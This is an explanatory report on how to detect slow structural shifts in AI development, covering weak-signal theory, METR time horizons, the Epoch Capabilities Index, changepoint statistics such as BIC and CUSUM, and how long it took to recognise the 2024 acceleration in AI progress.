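# Detecting Weak Signals of Slow Structural Shifts in AI Development

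## What is a weak signal, and what counts as a slow structural shift in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes partly through events, such as the release of a new model, and partly through gradual shifts that no single event marks. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every seven months, or growing a little more than threefold a year. After METR revised its test in early 2026, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Many of the models behind the faster estimate had by then been public, with published scores, for months. Researchers who study weak signals ask how an observer could notice such a shift while the evidence is still thin, without raising an alarm at every fluctuation in the data.

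### Ansoff and the firms that had planning systems

The term "weak signal" comes from business strategy, where it emerged after the oil shock of 1973. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Crises had overtaken one company after another since the early 1950s, and the usual explanation was that these firms lacked such systems.

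Ansoff blamed information about threats that reached managers too late for an effective response, and a corporate planning cycle that was too slow to keep up with fast events. *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* (Arnold, 1981), a German critique, describes the habit of mind behind both faults. Conventional planning starts from a decision and then looks for the information that decision requires, so managers ignore anything vague until it becomes specific. Ansoff instead started from the information at hand, however poor, and asked which decisions it could already support.

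To do that, a firm has to grade what it knows. Ansoff distinguished five states of knowledge, illustrated here with an imaginary company that answers customer calls for other businesses:

1. Managers sense a threat or an opportunity but cannot name it. Something is changing in how people look for help.
2. They know the source, in this case chatbots built on language models.
3. They know the shape of the threat: which calls will move to chatbots, how many, and roughly when.
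4. They know the possible responses, such as retraining staff or selling a chatbot of their own.
5. They can forecast what each response would bring.

In *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, Mankelwicz and Kitahara place the weak signal in the first two states. They interpret Ansoff as believing that managers usually perceive such signals but then search for more information too little and too late.

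Ansoff argued that a firm's response to a threat should grow with its knowledge of the threat. When information is vaguest, the firm can only watch more closely. As it learns more, it can make itself more flexible, for instance by signing shorter contracts, and with good information it can act directly on the threat. This approach was meant to resolve a dilemma from Ansoff's 1975 paper, which Hiltunen (2010) quotes in the doctoral thesis *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*: a firm that waits for adequate information will be surprised, but a firm that accepts vague information cannot plan properly with it. Small early steps keep the firm's options open until the signal strengthens. The logic seems sound, though Hiltunen notes that Ansoff offered no practical cases of a company using such a system, and that managers would struggle to say how strong a given signal is.

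### Weak to whom, and known when?

Researchers after Ansoff did not agree on what "weak signal" meant. Barbara van Veen and Roland Ortt read 152 papers on how top managers perceive early signals for *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (2021). Only 68 of the papers described what a weak signal was, and the most popular description appeared five times. Van Veen and Ortt broke the 68 descriptions into 30 keywords and found that 23 of these appeared in at most a tenth of the descriptions. Joining the four most common keywords gave "an emerging phenomenon with significant impact", which describes a strong signal equally well. So they ran a cluster analysis, which groups similar items statistically, and found that neither academic field nor period explained the disagreement. A second analysis sorted the descriptions into six groups by meaning.

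In the definition they built from those groups, a weak signal is a perception of something strategically relevant that lies far from the perceiver's frame of reference, whether the perceiver detects it in the environment or assembles it from scattered pieces. Weakness therefore depends on the perceiver as well as the evidence. In the 1980s the internet was a strong signal to its inventors and a weak one to almost everybody else. Similarly, a benchmark result may be routine news to an AI researcher and mean nothing to a labour ministry.

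A weak signal is an early, ambiguous piece of evidence that a larger change may be under way. Noise is variation in the evidence that does not reflect a lasting change. A weak signal can also be defined by how far it lies from what the perceiver believes, which explains well why people discard weak signals. That definition is less useful for detecting real change, because a hoax or a fluke can also lie far from what the perceiver believes.

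Arnold's objection was more damaging. Ansoff illustrated the scheme with historical cases, and Arnold suspected that weak signals might simply be items people can pick out only once they know the outcome. A system built on such items could not give early warning. The objection is hard to answer for lists of ignored warnings compiled after the fact, because those lists leave out equally odd items that led nowhere.

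This objection is weaker when observers choose an indicator, meaning a defined and repeatedly measured quantity, and write down in advance which reading would count as evidence of a shift. Readings that come to nothing then stay on the record. But Arnold also argued that a receiver with no prior idea of the coming event will register only noise. Indicators do little to solve this problem, because they cover only shifts that somebody has already imagined.

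### Slope, level and composition

A structural shift is a lasting change in the pace, level or make-up of a process. Such shifts can surprise people even when they are gradual. Futurists use the term "wild card" for an improbable, high-impact surprise, and Hiltunen sorted fifteen of their examples by speed. Four were truly sudden, such as an asteroid strike. Seven were gradual, including the moves from horse to car and from typewriter to computer, and the other four could be classed as either.

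The shift in the opening example is a lasting change of slope. The line on the chart became steeper when growth reached tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A trend break is the point where a slope or level changes and stays changed.

A change of level looks different from a change of slope in the long run. If a new training method doubled the length of task that every later model could handle, and progress then continued at its old speed, the trend line would jump once and then run parallel to its former course. For the first few months, though, an observer could hardly tell the two apart, and the difference matters a great deal for any forecast. This doubt applied even to the 2024 speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* included a forecast that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable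 share of spending on computation. In November 2026 METR still found some capabilities growing exponentially.

When the composition of a total changes, the total can keep its usual trend even though its parts do not. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that reinforcement learning had driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful. An average over all tasks could rise smoothly while checkable tasks accounted for a growing share of the gain. The METR result shows uneven abilities at one date, and repeated measurement would be needed to tell whether the mix is changing.

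Shifts of all three forms can occur in each of three areas. Capability is what the best models can do. Deployment is who uses AI, how much, and for what work. Concentration of power is how few companies, governments or people control the most capable systems and the resources behind them. It depends largely on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The evidence differs between the areas. There are many measures of capability, but each measures something slightly different from what people care about. Deployment data come from surveys and payrolls, often arrive late, and mix the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy. For concentration of power, it is not even obvious what to count.

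### Two yardsticks of capability

METR's time horizon is the source of the figures above. Its name misleads many readers, who take it for the time an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by human effort: the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, has each model attempt every task six times, and fits a curve through the results. In symbols, if a task takes a human time t, then

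log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t),

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the log-odds are zero, which is an even chance.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The humans start without the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that a model can replace a day of an employee's work. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter.

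The slope of METR's time horizon trend holds up better than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

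Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress would seem to speed up as models crossed this range, even if their underlying ability rose steadily. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

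The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one measure of capability, because a single benchmark can no longer separate models once they score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses models that had taken several of the benchmarks to work out which were harder. The method places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, and one of its stated uses is to detect rapid accelerations.

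Epoch AI's index resembles an IQ score. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers mean nothing in themselves, but differences between scores and changes in the slope are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, which inflates some scores. Epoch also refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so older models' scores may change slightly. Today's curve for 2024 is therefore not quite the one an observer could have drawn at the time.

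### Why early detection costs false alarms

A hit is a report of a shift that is really happening, a false alarm is a report of one that isn't, and a miss is a real shift that nobody reports. The base rate is how often shifts of a given kind occur. Detection lag is the time between the start of a shift and its reliable detection, and lead time is the time then left to act before the main consequences arrive.

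A small calculation shows how these conflict. Suppose an observer reads an indicator once a month. The readings are normally distributed around a trend with a standard deviation of one point, and each month's deviation is independent of the last. Structural shifts occur once every five years, and each causes a lasting increase of one point. The observer raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the old trend by more than a chosen threshold.

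| Alarm threshold | Noise (standard deviation) | Average detection lag | One false alarm about every | False alarms per real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 2 months | 6 months | about 9 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 6 months | 44 months | just over 1 |
| 1 point | half a point | 2 months | 44 months | just over 1 |

Lowering the threshold from two points to one cuts the detection lag by four months but produces about nine false alarms for every real shift. The ratio is this high largely because shifts are rare, which leaves many quiet months in which noise can cross the threshold. However, if the consequences arrive five months after a shift begins, the two-point threshold will warn too late or not at all in about 42% of cases, compared with 3% for the one-point threshold.

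As the bottom row of the table shows, halving the indicator's noise improves both figures at once. Averaging several readings also reduces noise, but it takes time and so brings back the lag. When better data aren't available, the remaining option is to make false alarms less harmful, as Ansoff's graduated response does. Nine false alarms per shift would be intolerable if each led a company to close a division, but bearable if each led an analyst to spend a week watching more closely.

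## How can a change of trend be told from noise in the data?

The observer in the monthly example already knew the old trend, the size of the noise and the size of the shift. People who follow AI have to estimate all three from one short series, often a few dozen model releases. Some want to know whether and when the trend broke, while others want to decide with each new reading whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians have separate methods for these two tasks.

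### One line or two

An observer looking for a trend break in 20 readings of a capability score over time first fits one straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The observer then treats each date in turn as a possible break, fits two lines that meet there, and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum.

The broken line never fits worse than the straight one, because it can copy the straight line by giving both parts the same slope. A better fit is therefore no evidence of a break. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes the usual remedy, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter:

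BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of readings. The observer prefers the model with the lower BIC. If the errors are normally distributed, the first term becomes n × log(squared error / n), plus a constant that is the same for both models.

Suppose the straight line, fitted to 20 readings, leaves a squared error of 10. It has three parameters (level, slope and size of the noise) and a BIC of −4.9. The broken line has five, because it adds a second slope and a break date. If it lowers the squared error to 8, its BIC is −3.3, which is higher, so the observer keeps the straight line. If it lowers the squared error to 7, its BIC is −6.0 and the observer accepts the break. The break must reduce the squared error by about 26% to be accepted with 20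 readings, but only by about 9% with 100.

Statisticians do not agree on how heavily to penalise the break date, which is an unusual parameter because it has no true value when there is no break. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (2024) counts the parameters of each segment but not the break dates. By that count, the break in the example would need to remove only 14% of the error. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) adjusts the penalty of a related criterion to suit broken lines. In simulations, the adjusted version generally did better than BIC, but BIC sometimes matched or slightly beat it, for instance where the change was small. With short series, the choice of criterion can therefore determine whether an analysis finds a break.

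A series can also seem to change slope when the underlying trend has not changed, if the error in one reading carries over into the next. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. AI data are prone to it because analysts often plot only the models that set a record, so after one unusually strong model, they plot no later model until one beats it.

Another check is to compare how well different curves predict new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a line with a possible break selected by BIC. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also dropped data points to see whether the ranking changed. Testing predictions on later data protects against overfitting, but it takes time, because a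 break can improve a curve's predictions only for data that arrive after it.

### Watching a series as it arrives

An observer who refits the lines every month also gives chance a new opportunity each month to produce a break. Methods for live monitoring take this into account. The simplest compares each new reading with a fixed threshold, as in the monthly example, and forgets everything before it. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

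S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + y(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

In this formula, y(t) is the new reading's distance above the old trend, in standard deviations of the noise. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the observer wants to detect. The total S falls back towards zero while readings scatter around the old trend and climbs when they stay above it. The observer raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

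The table shows the chart applied to ten invented readings, with k = 0.5 and h = 3. The level rises by one point from month 5.

| Month | Reading (points above the old trend) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 3.3 (alarm) |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes in month 9, on the fifth reading after the shift, although no single reading reached two points. The total was last at zero in month 4, which puts the start of the shift at month 5. A threshold of 0.5 would have produced a false alarm in month 3.

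By a standard approximation, this CUSUM chart takes a little over six months on average to detect a one-point shift, about as long as the two-point threshold on single readings, but its false alarms come about ten years apart rather than 44 months. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives figures for a stricter version that detects shifts in both directions. That version takes about 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for a chart that flags only single readings beyond three standard deviations. The single-reading chart is slightly quicker to detect a sudden jump of three standard deviations, so CUSUM suits gradual shifts better than shocks.

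A steeper slope takes longer to detect than a jump, because the gap from the old trend starts near zero. With no noise and an extra slope of 0.2 points a month, the total would pass 3 in month 8, when the series would be 1.6 points above the old trend.

How much delay does each reduction in false alarms cost? The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, gives a formula that holds when false alarms are rare. For a shift in the level of normally distributed readings it becomes

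average detection lag ≈ 2 × log(average time between false alarms) × (noise / shift)²

The lag grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so if the shift is as large as the noise, doubling that time adds only about 1.4 readings. The lag is also inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to find. Under the formula's assumptions, no method can do better in the long run. In one simulated run by Xie and colleagues, CUSUM took 60 readings to catch a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see on a chart.

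The theory assumes that the observer knows how the data behave before and after the shift, and that readings are independent. Data on AI seldom meet either condition, so detection will usually work less well than the theory predicts.

### Putting the base rate into the method

CUSUM takes no account of how common shifts are. Bayesian methods start from an assumed base rate and update it with every reading. In the version that Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe, the observer tracks the probability that a shift has already happened. Let p be the chance of a shift in any one month. For the invented series, the update is

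odds(t) = (odds(t−1) + p) / (1 − p) × exp(y(t) − 0.5)

The last factor is the probability of the new reading if the one-point shift has happened, divided by its probability if the shift has not happened. If shifts come once every five years, p is 1/60, and the probability of a shift is 3% in month 4, 20% in month 6 and 47% in month 8. It is 65% in month 9, when the CUSUM alarm goes off, and 84% in month 10. From the same readings, an observer who expected a shift every year would have reached 60% by month 6 and 93% by month 9. Much of the disagreement between people looking at the same chart of AI progress may come from different, unstated base rates.

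That calculation still assumes a shift of known size. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop the assumption by tracking the "run length", the time since the last break. With each new reading their algorithm does the following:

1. For every possible run length, it computes how probable the new reading was, given only the readings in that run.
2. It multiplies each result by the current probability of that run length and by the chance that no break occurs. Each run then grows by one step.
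3. It adds up the matching products for the case in which a break does occur, and assigns the total to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the results so that all the probabilities add up to one.

The algorithm gives a probability for each possible age of the current trend, such as 70% that it is eleven months old and 20% that it began last month. Adams and MacKay ran it on measurements from a drilled well, on a century of British coal-mining disasters and on daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, the period of the oil shock that prompted Ansoff's work. They had to choose the expected time between breaks in advance, such as 250 trading days for the stock returns. They marked known events on the charts but did not count false alarms, so the examples show that the method runs but give little idea of how often it errs.

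### How soon would the ECI show a doubled pace?

For AI there is one direct test of how fast a monitor could detect an acceleration, and it uses the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. That model predicts a score from one equation:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, to relate an AI model's capability to its benchmark score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's index, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21. Epoch fits the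 capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so an error in the slopes can look like a change in the models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting acceleration on simulated data, where they knew the true trend. Capability rose at the historical rate of 0.55 units a year (on the paper's own scale) until a set date, then faster by a chosen factor, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. The detector used the remaining scores to estimate the models' capabilities, fitted a broken line to the most capable models, and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by more than a set ratio.

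With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the detector found a doubled pace within two to three months. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration mattered much less, and the detector found fourfold and eightfold speed-ups hardly any sooner than a doubling. Perhaps more of the very fast models' scores fell into the discarded range near 100%. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

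Ho and colleagues also tested the detector on simulated histories with a constant pace, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The researchers called the method ad hoc and recommended it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

Trends estimated over short windows are unreliable. If three leading models appear over three months, and each capability estimate has an error of 0.05 units (a noise level the paper gives as an example), the slope through those three points has a standard error of about 0.28 units a year, half the normal pace of progress. If the same three models appear over a year, the standard error falls to 0.07. Two to three months is probably also optimistic for a real observer, because a simulated model has its scores on the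 day it appears, while the real ECI can't be calculated until somebody runs the benchmarks.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an observer runs a detector like this one on 1,000 occasions, and an acceleration is really under way on 200 of them, a base rate of 20%. If the detector catches 90% of real accelerations, it gives 180 correct alarms. It also gives false alarms on 38% of the other 800 occasions, or 304 times. Of the 484 alarms, 180 are correct, so the probability of an acceleration after an alarm is about 37%.

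An alarm nearly doubles the observer's estimated probability of acceleration from 20%, but no acceleration remains more likely. After an alarm, the probability would be 62% at the low end of the simulated false-alarm range (14%) and 29% at the high end. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, since it lowers the probability to about 4%.

A second indicator might catch 80% of real accelerations and give false alarms 20% of the time. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it would confirm 144 of the 180 correct alarms and about 61 of the 304 false ones. When both give an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration rises to about 70%.

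The second indicator is so valuable because its errors are independent of the detector's. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, all 160 of its false alarms would coincide with false alarms from the detector, and all 160 of its correct alarms would coincide with correct ones. The probability of a real change in trend when both gave an alarm would then be only 50%, even though each indicator would be as accurate as before.

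AI indicators tend to overlap. Most of them test the same few models from the same developers, and a company that tunes a model for coding raises several indicators at once. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). This is some evidence that both measure something real, but it also means that an alarm from one adds rather little information after an alarm from the other.

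Two indicators can also share a flaw in their construction. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a flaw might explain the speed-up that both the ECI and METR's time horizon showed around 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared then, and they separated models of similar ability about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. They also concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. METR's test has a similar change, from short software exercises to longer tasks. Steady progress could look like a speed-up as models moved from the tests that separated them less sharply to those that separated them more. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive.

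One of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML, offers a partial check. It is a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, and it showed no acceleration, as the essay's theory predicts. Epoch AI suggests another reason, which is that WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the new kind of model, so a real break would have been hard to see. The result is therefore consistent with a measurement flaw, an uneven speed-up or too little data.

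### Warning signs from ecology

All these methods look for a shift that has already begun. Ecologists have looked for statistics that change beforehand. Their classic case is a shallow lake that takes in more and more fertiliser from nearby farms. The water stays clear for years and then turns murky within a short time, and cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level does not clear it. Near such a tipping point the lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances such as storms. A simple model captures this:

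x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + new disturbance

Here x is the lake's distance from its normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading. As the tipping point approaches, φ rises towards 1, so neighbouring readings become more alike and autocorrelation rises. The variance of x also rises, because it equals the variance of the disturbances divided by (1 − φ²). It roughly quadruples when φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

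These warnings appear only when a system loses stability gradually, so they would not precede a flood that tips a healthy lake overnight. Rougher weather can also raise the variance and cause a false alarm. Neither statistic shows when the shift will happen. Distinguishing a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence takes about 125 readings in each of two periods, or about twenty years of monthly data in total.

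Few AI series come close to that length, and most do not fit the model. Capability scores do not fluctuate around a stable level to which they return. An analyst could subtract the trend and study the remainder, but if the trend has already bent and the analyst subtracts a straight line, the bend will produce high variance and autocorrelation in the remainder. The apparent early warning would then reflect a change that had already happened. The method would be better suited to daily data on a fairly stable quantity, such as each AI provider's share of traffic in a settled market, but so far AI markets have rarely been settled for long.

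### Start dates, samples and scales

All the methods described so far take the data series as given, but different reasonable choices of data can produce different estimates. Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results were sparse, and found a pace of 0.55 units a year. When they added the earlier models, the pace fell to 0.42 units a year, and the estimated acceleration shrank from 1.95-fold to about 1.7-fold.

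The choice of which models to plot can also affect the apparent trend. If a company splits one large improvement into five small releases, a chart with one point per release gains five points in a short time, and progress can seem to quicken. Epoch AI therefore prepared each of its four series in four ways: only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of three large developers, a daily series that carried the best score forward, and a daily series that drew a line from one record to the next. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions, so the choice of sample is unlikely to have produced them. The exact growth rate was less certain, because several differently shaped accelerating curves predicted the data about equally well.

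An observer who tries many versions of an analysis and reports only the most striking one loses the protection that BIC or a CUSUM threshold provides. If each of 20 independent analyses had a 5% chance of showing a break in a steady series, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would show it. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance is lower, though still well above 5%. The observer therefore has to fix the start date and the sample in advance, along with the alarm reading, or else publish all the versions.

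An observer can fix the scale beforehand just as easily, but it is harder to say which scale is right. METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that step is larger than all the progress from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, which is quick but in line with the months before it. A series that doubles every year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale a two-line fit will show a break in it whenever there are enough readings. The observer can use BIC to compare a straight line with a broken one on either scale, but not to decide whether minutes or doublings come closer to what people mean by capability.

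## How long did it take to recognise that AI progress sped up in 2024?

The 2024 speed-up is the best real test of these methods, because several groups have since dated it and the models' release dates are all public. Most estimates put the speed-up near April 2024 and the new pace at a little under twice the old one. The first published hint of it came 11 months after that date, and firm support came almost two years after.

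### Who knew what, and when

The two series that later revealed the break did not exist in 2024. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and Epoch AI's index came later. Observers in 2024 had separate benchmarks, and models soon reached the ceiling on many of them. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before they answer.

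METR's paper of March 2025 covered models going back to 2019 and reported that time horizons doubled every seven months. METR also noted that the pace since 2024 looked more like one doubling every four months, but only about six models supported that figure, so it kept seven months as its headline estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. A seven-month doubling would have taken that to about three hours by February 2026, and a four-month doubling to about seven. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out that month.

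The next evidence came in December 2025, when *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, applied its acceleration detector to real benchmark scores. The slope of the fitted line changed in April 2024. The best models had gained 0.352 capability units a year before that date and gained 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The detector's threshold was a ratio of 2, so it did not flag an acceleration, some twenty months after the change.

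Epoch AI then ran a similar fit on its index, using data up to 17 December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 had set a record when they came out. A broken line through those 17 points fitted best with a break on 8 April 2024, where the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The BIC was 50.4 for a straight line and 47.0 for the broken one. Epoch AI converted that difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data were 5.7 times as probable under the broken line. An observer who had put the chance of a break at 20% would have raised it to about 59%.

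In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the original method but used a larger set of tasks, adding longer ones and dropping some flawed ones. The new estimate of the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone.

| Date | Publication | Months after April 2024 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR's first time horizon paper | 11 | Doubling every seven months, perhaps every four since 2024 |
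| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues | 20 | Pace up 1.95 times, just under the alarm threshold |
| Mid-December 2025 at the earliest | Epoch AI, fit to its index | 20 or more | Pace up 1.85 times |
| January 2026 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 21 | Doubling every three to four months |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI, comparison of curves | 24 | Speed-up in three measures of four |

### Why the simulated detector was so much faster

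In simulations, Ho and colleagues' detector took two to three months to identify a doubling in the pace of progress. Recognising the 2024 speed-up took longer, partly because the instruments had to be built first. METR reported its suspicion of a speed-up in the same paper that introduced the time horizon, so it could hardly have done so sooner with that measure.

The real data were also far sparser. A typical simulation had about 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models were spread over four years. Only six of them came before the break, and the first three of those appeared within two months of one another. An observer would therefore have had to judge any acceleration against an old slope estimated from a few uncertain points. Epoch AI's range for the earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, is 82 to 110.

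The evidence was no better just after the break. Based on Epoch AI's slopes, the frontier rose above its old trend by about 0.6 points a month. After three months the gap would have been less than two points, when the uncertainty range for a leading model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 12 points wide. Three models set records in those three months (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro), and then none did until September. After a year the gap would have been about seven points, and the ranges for the best models had narrowed to about five points. Even an observer who had Epoch AI's index from the start would probably have needed most of a year to recognise the change.

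Caution also slowed recognition. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how doubt about the trend affected a forecast. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted where time horizons would stand at the end of the year. The long-run pace implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra thought it ambiguous whether the recent pace was faster, so the median forecast rose only to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in November METR found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week. That is roughly the top of Cotra's range, with more than a month of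 the year left.

The March 2025 note rested on six data points, too few to treat it as established, but an observer could still have planned for both doubling times from then on. That would have taken little effort and given them ten more months to plan than waiting for Time Horizon 1.1.

### Eight curves and four measures

A broken line can fit the data better than a straight one and still be the wrong shape. If progress had been curving upwards smoothly for years, a search for a break would still find one somewhere. Epoch AI's comparison, published on 16 April 2026, was the first of these analyses to test that possibility properly. Besides the straight line and the line with one optional break, it included five curves that steepen continuously, from one that bends only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The eighth candidate was a pair of unconnected lines,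 one for reasoning models and one for all others.

The four measures were Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted the following six months, starting with data up to January 2024 for METR's series and up to June 2024 for its own index.

Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. The two unconnected lines fit best overall, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. But several of the steepening curves fit almost as well, so it is unclear whether the new pace is steady or still rising.

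On WeirdML, the exception, a single straight line predicted best. The three measures that did accelerate are not very independent of each other, since all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI itself doubted that the speed-up was as general as the headline numbers suggest.

The winning curve also relies on some hindsight. Nobody could have drawn separate lines for reasoning models in the spring of 2024, because the category did not exist. The result is good evidence that a shift happened, but it gives little reason to think that an observer with the same eight curves would have caught it sooner.

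### When did it start, and why?

The April 2024 estimate of the break date is imprecise. Epoch AI resampled its 17 data points with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the lines each time. The broken line had a better BIC than the straight one in about 80% of the resamples. The middle 90% of the break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. If the true break falls within that date range, Time Horizon 1.1 came 17 to 34 months after it.

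The break dates estimated from METR's data are similarly lopsided. Refitting the broken line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models, gives a median break in late April 2024. Half of the dates fall between late February and early May, but 5% fall at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI instead found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon series.

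Part of this disagreement may come from METR's scale, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Frontier models crossed much of that range in 2024, going from under 9 minutes in April to about 30 in October, so some of the apparent burst in those months is probably an artefact of the scale.

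The artefact can't explain the growth that followed, though, because all of it lay above the flat range. From October 2024 to November 2025 the longest horizon rose from 30 minutes to 289, doubling every four months. This rate depends heavily on which model ends the series. If the series stops at OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 162 minutes and came out five days before Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the doubling time is more than five months.

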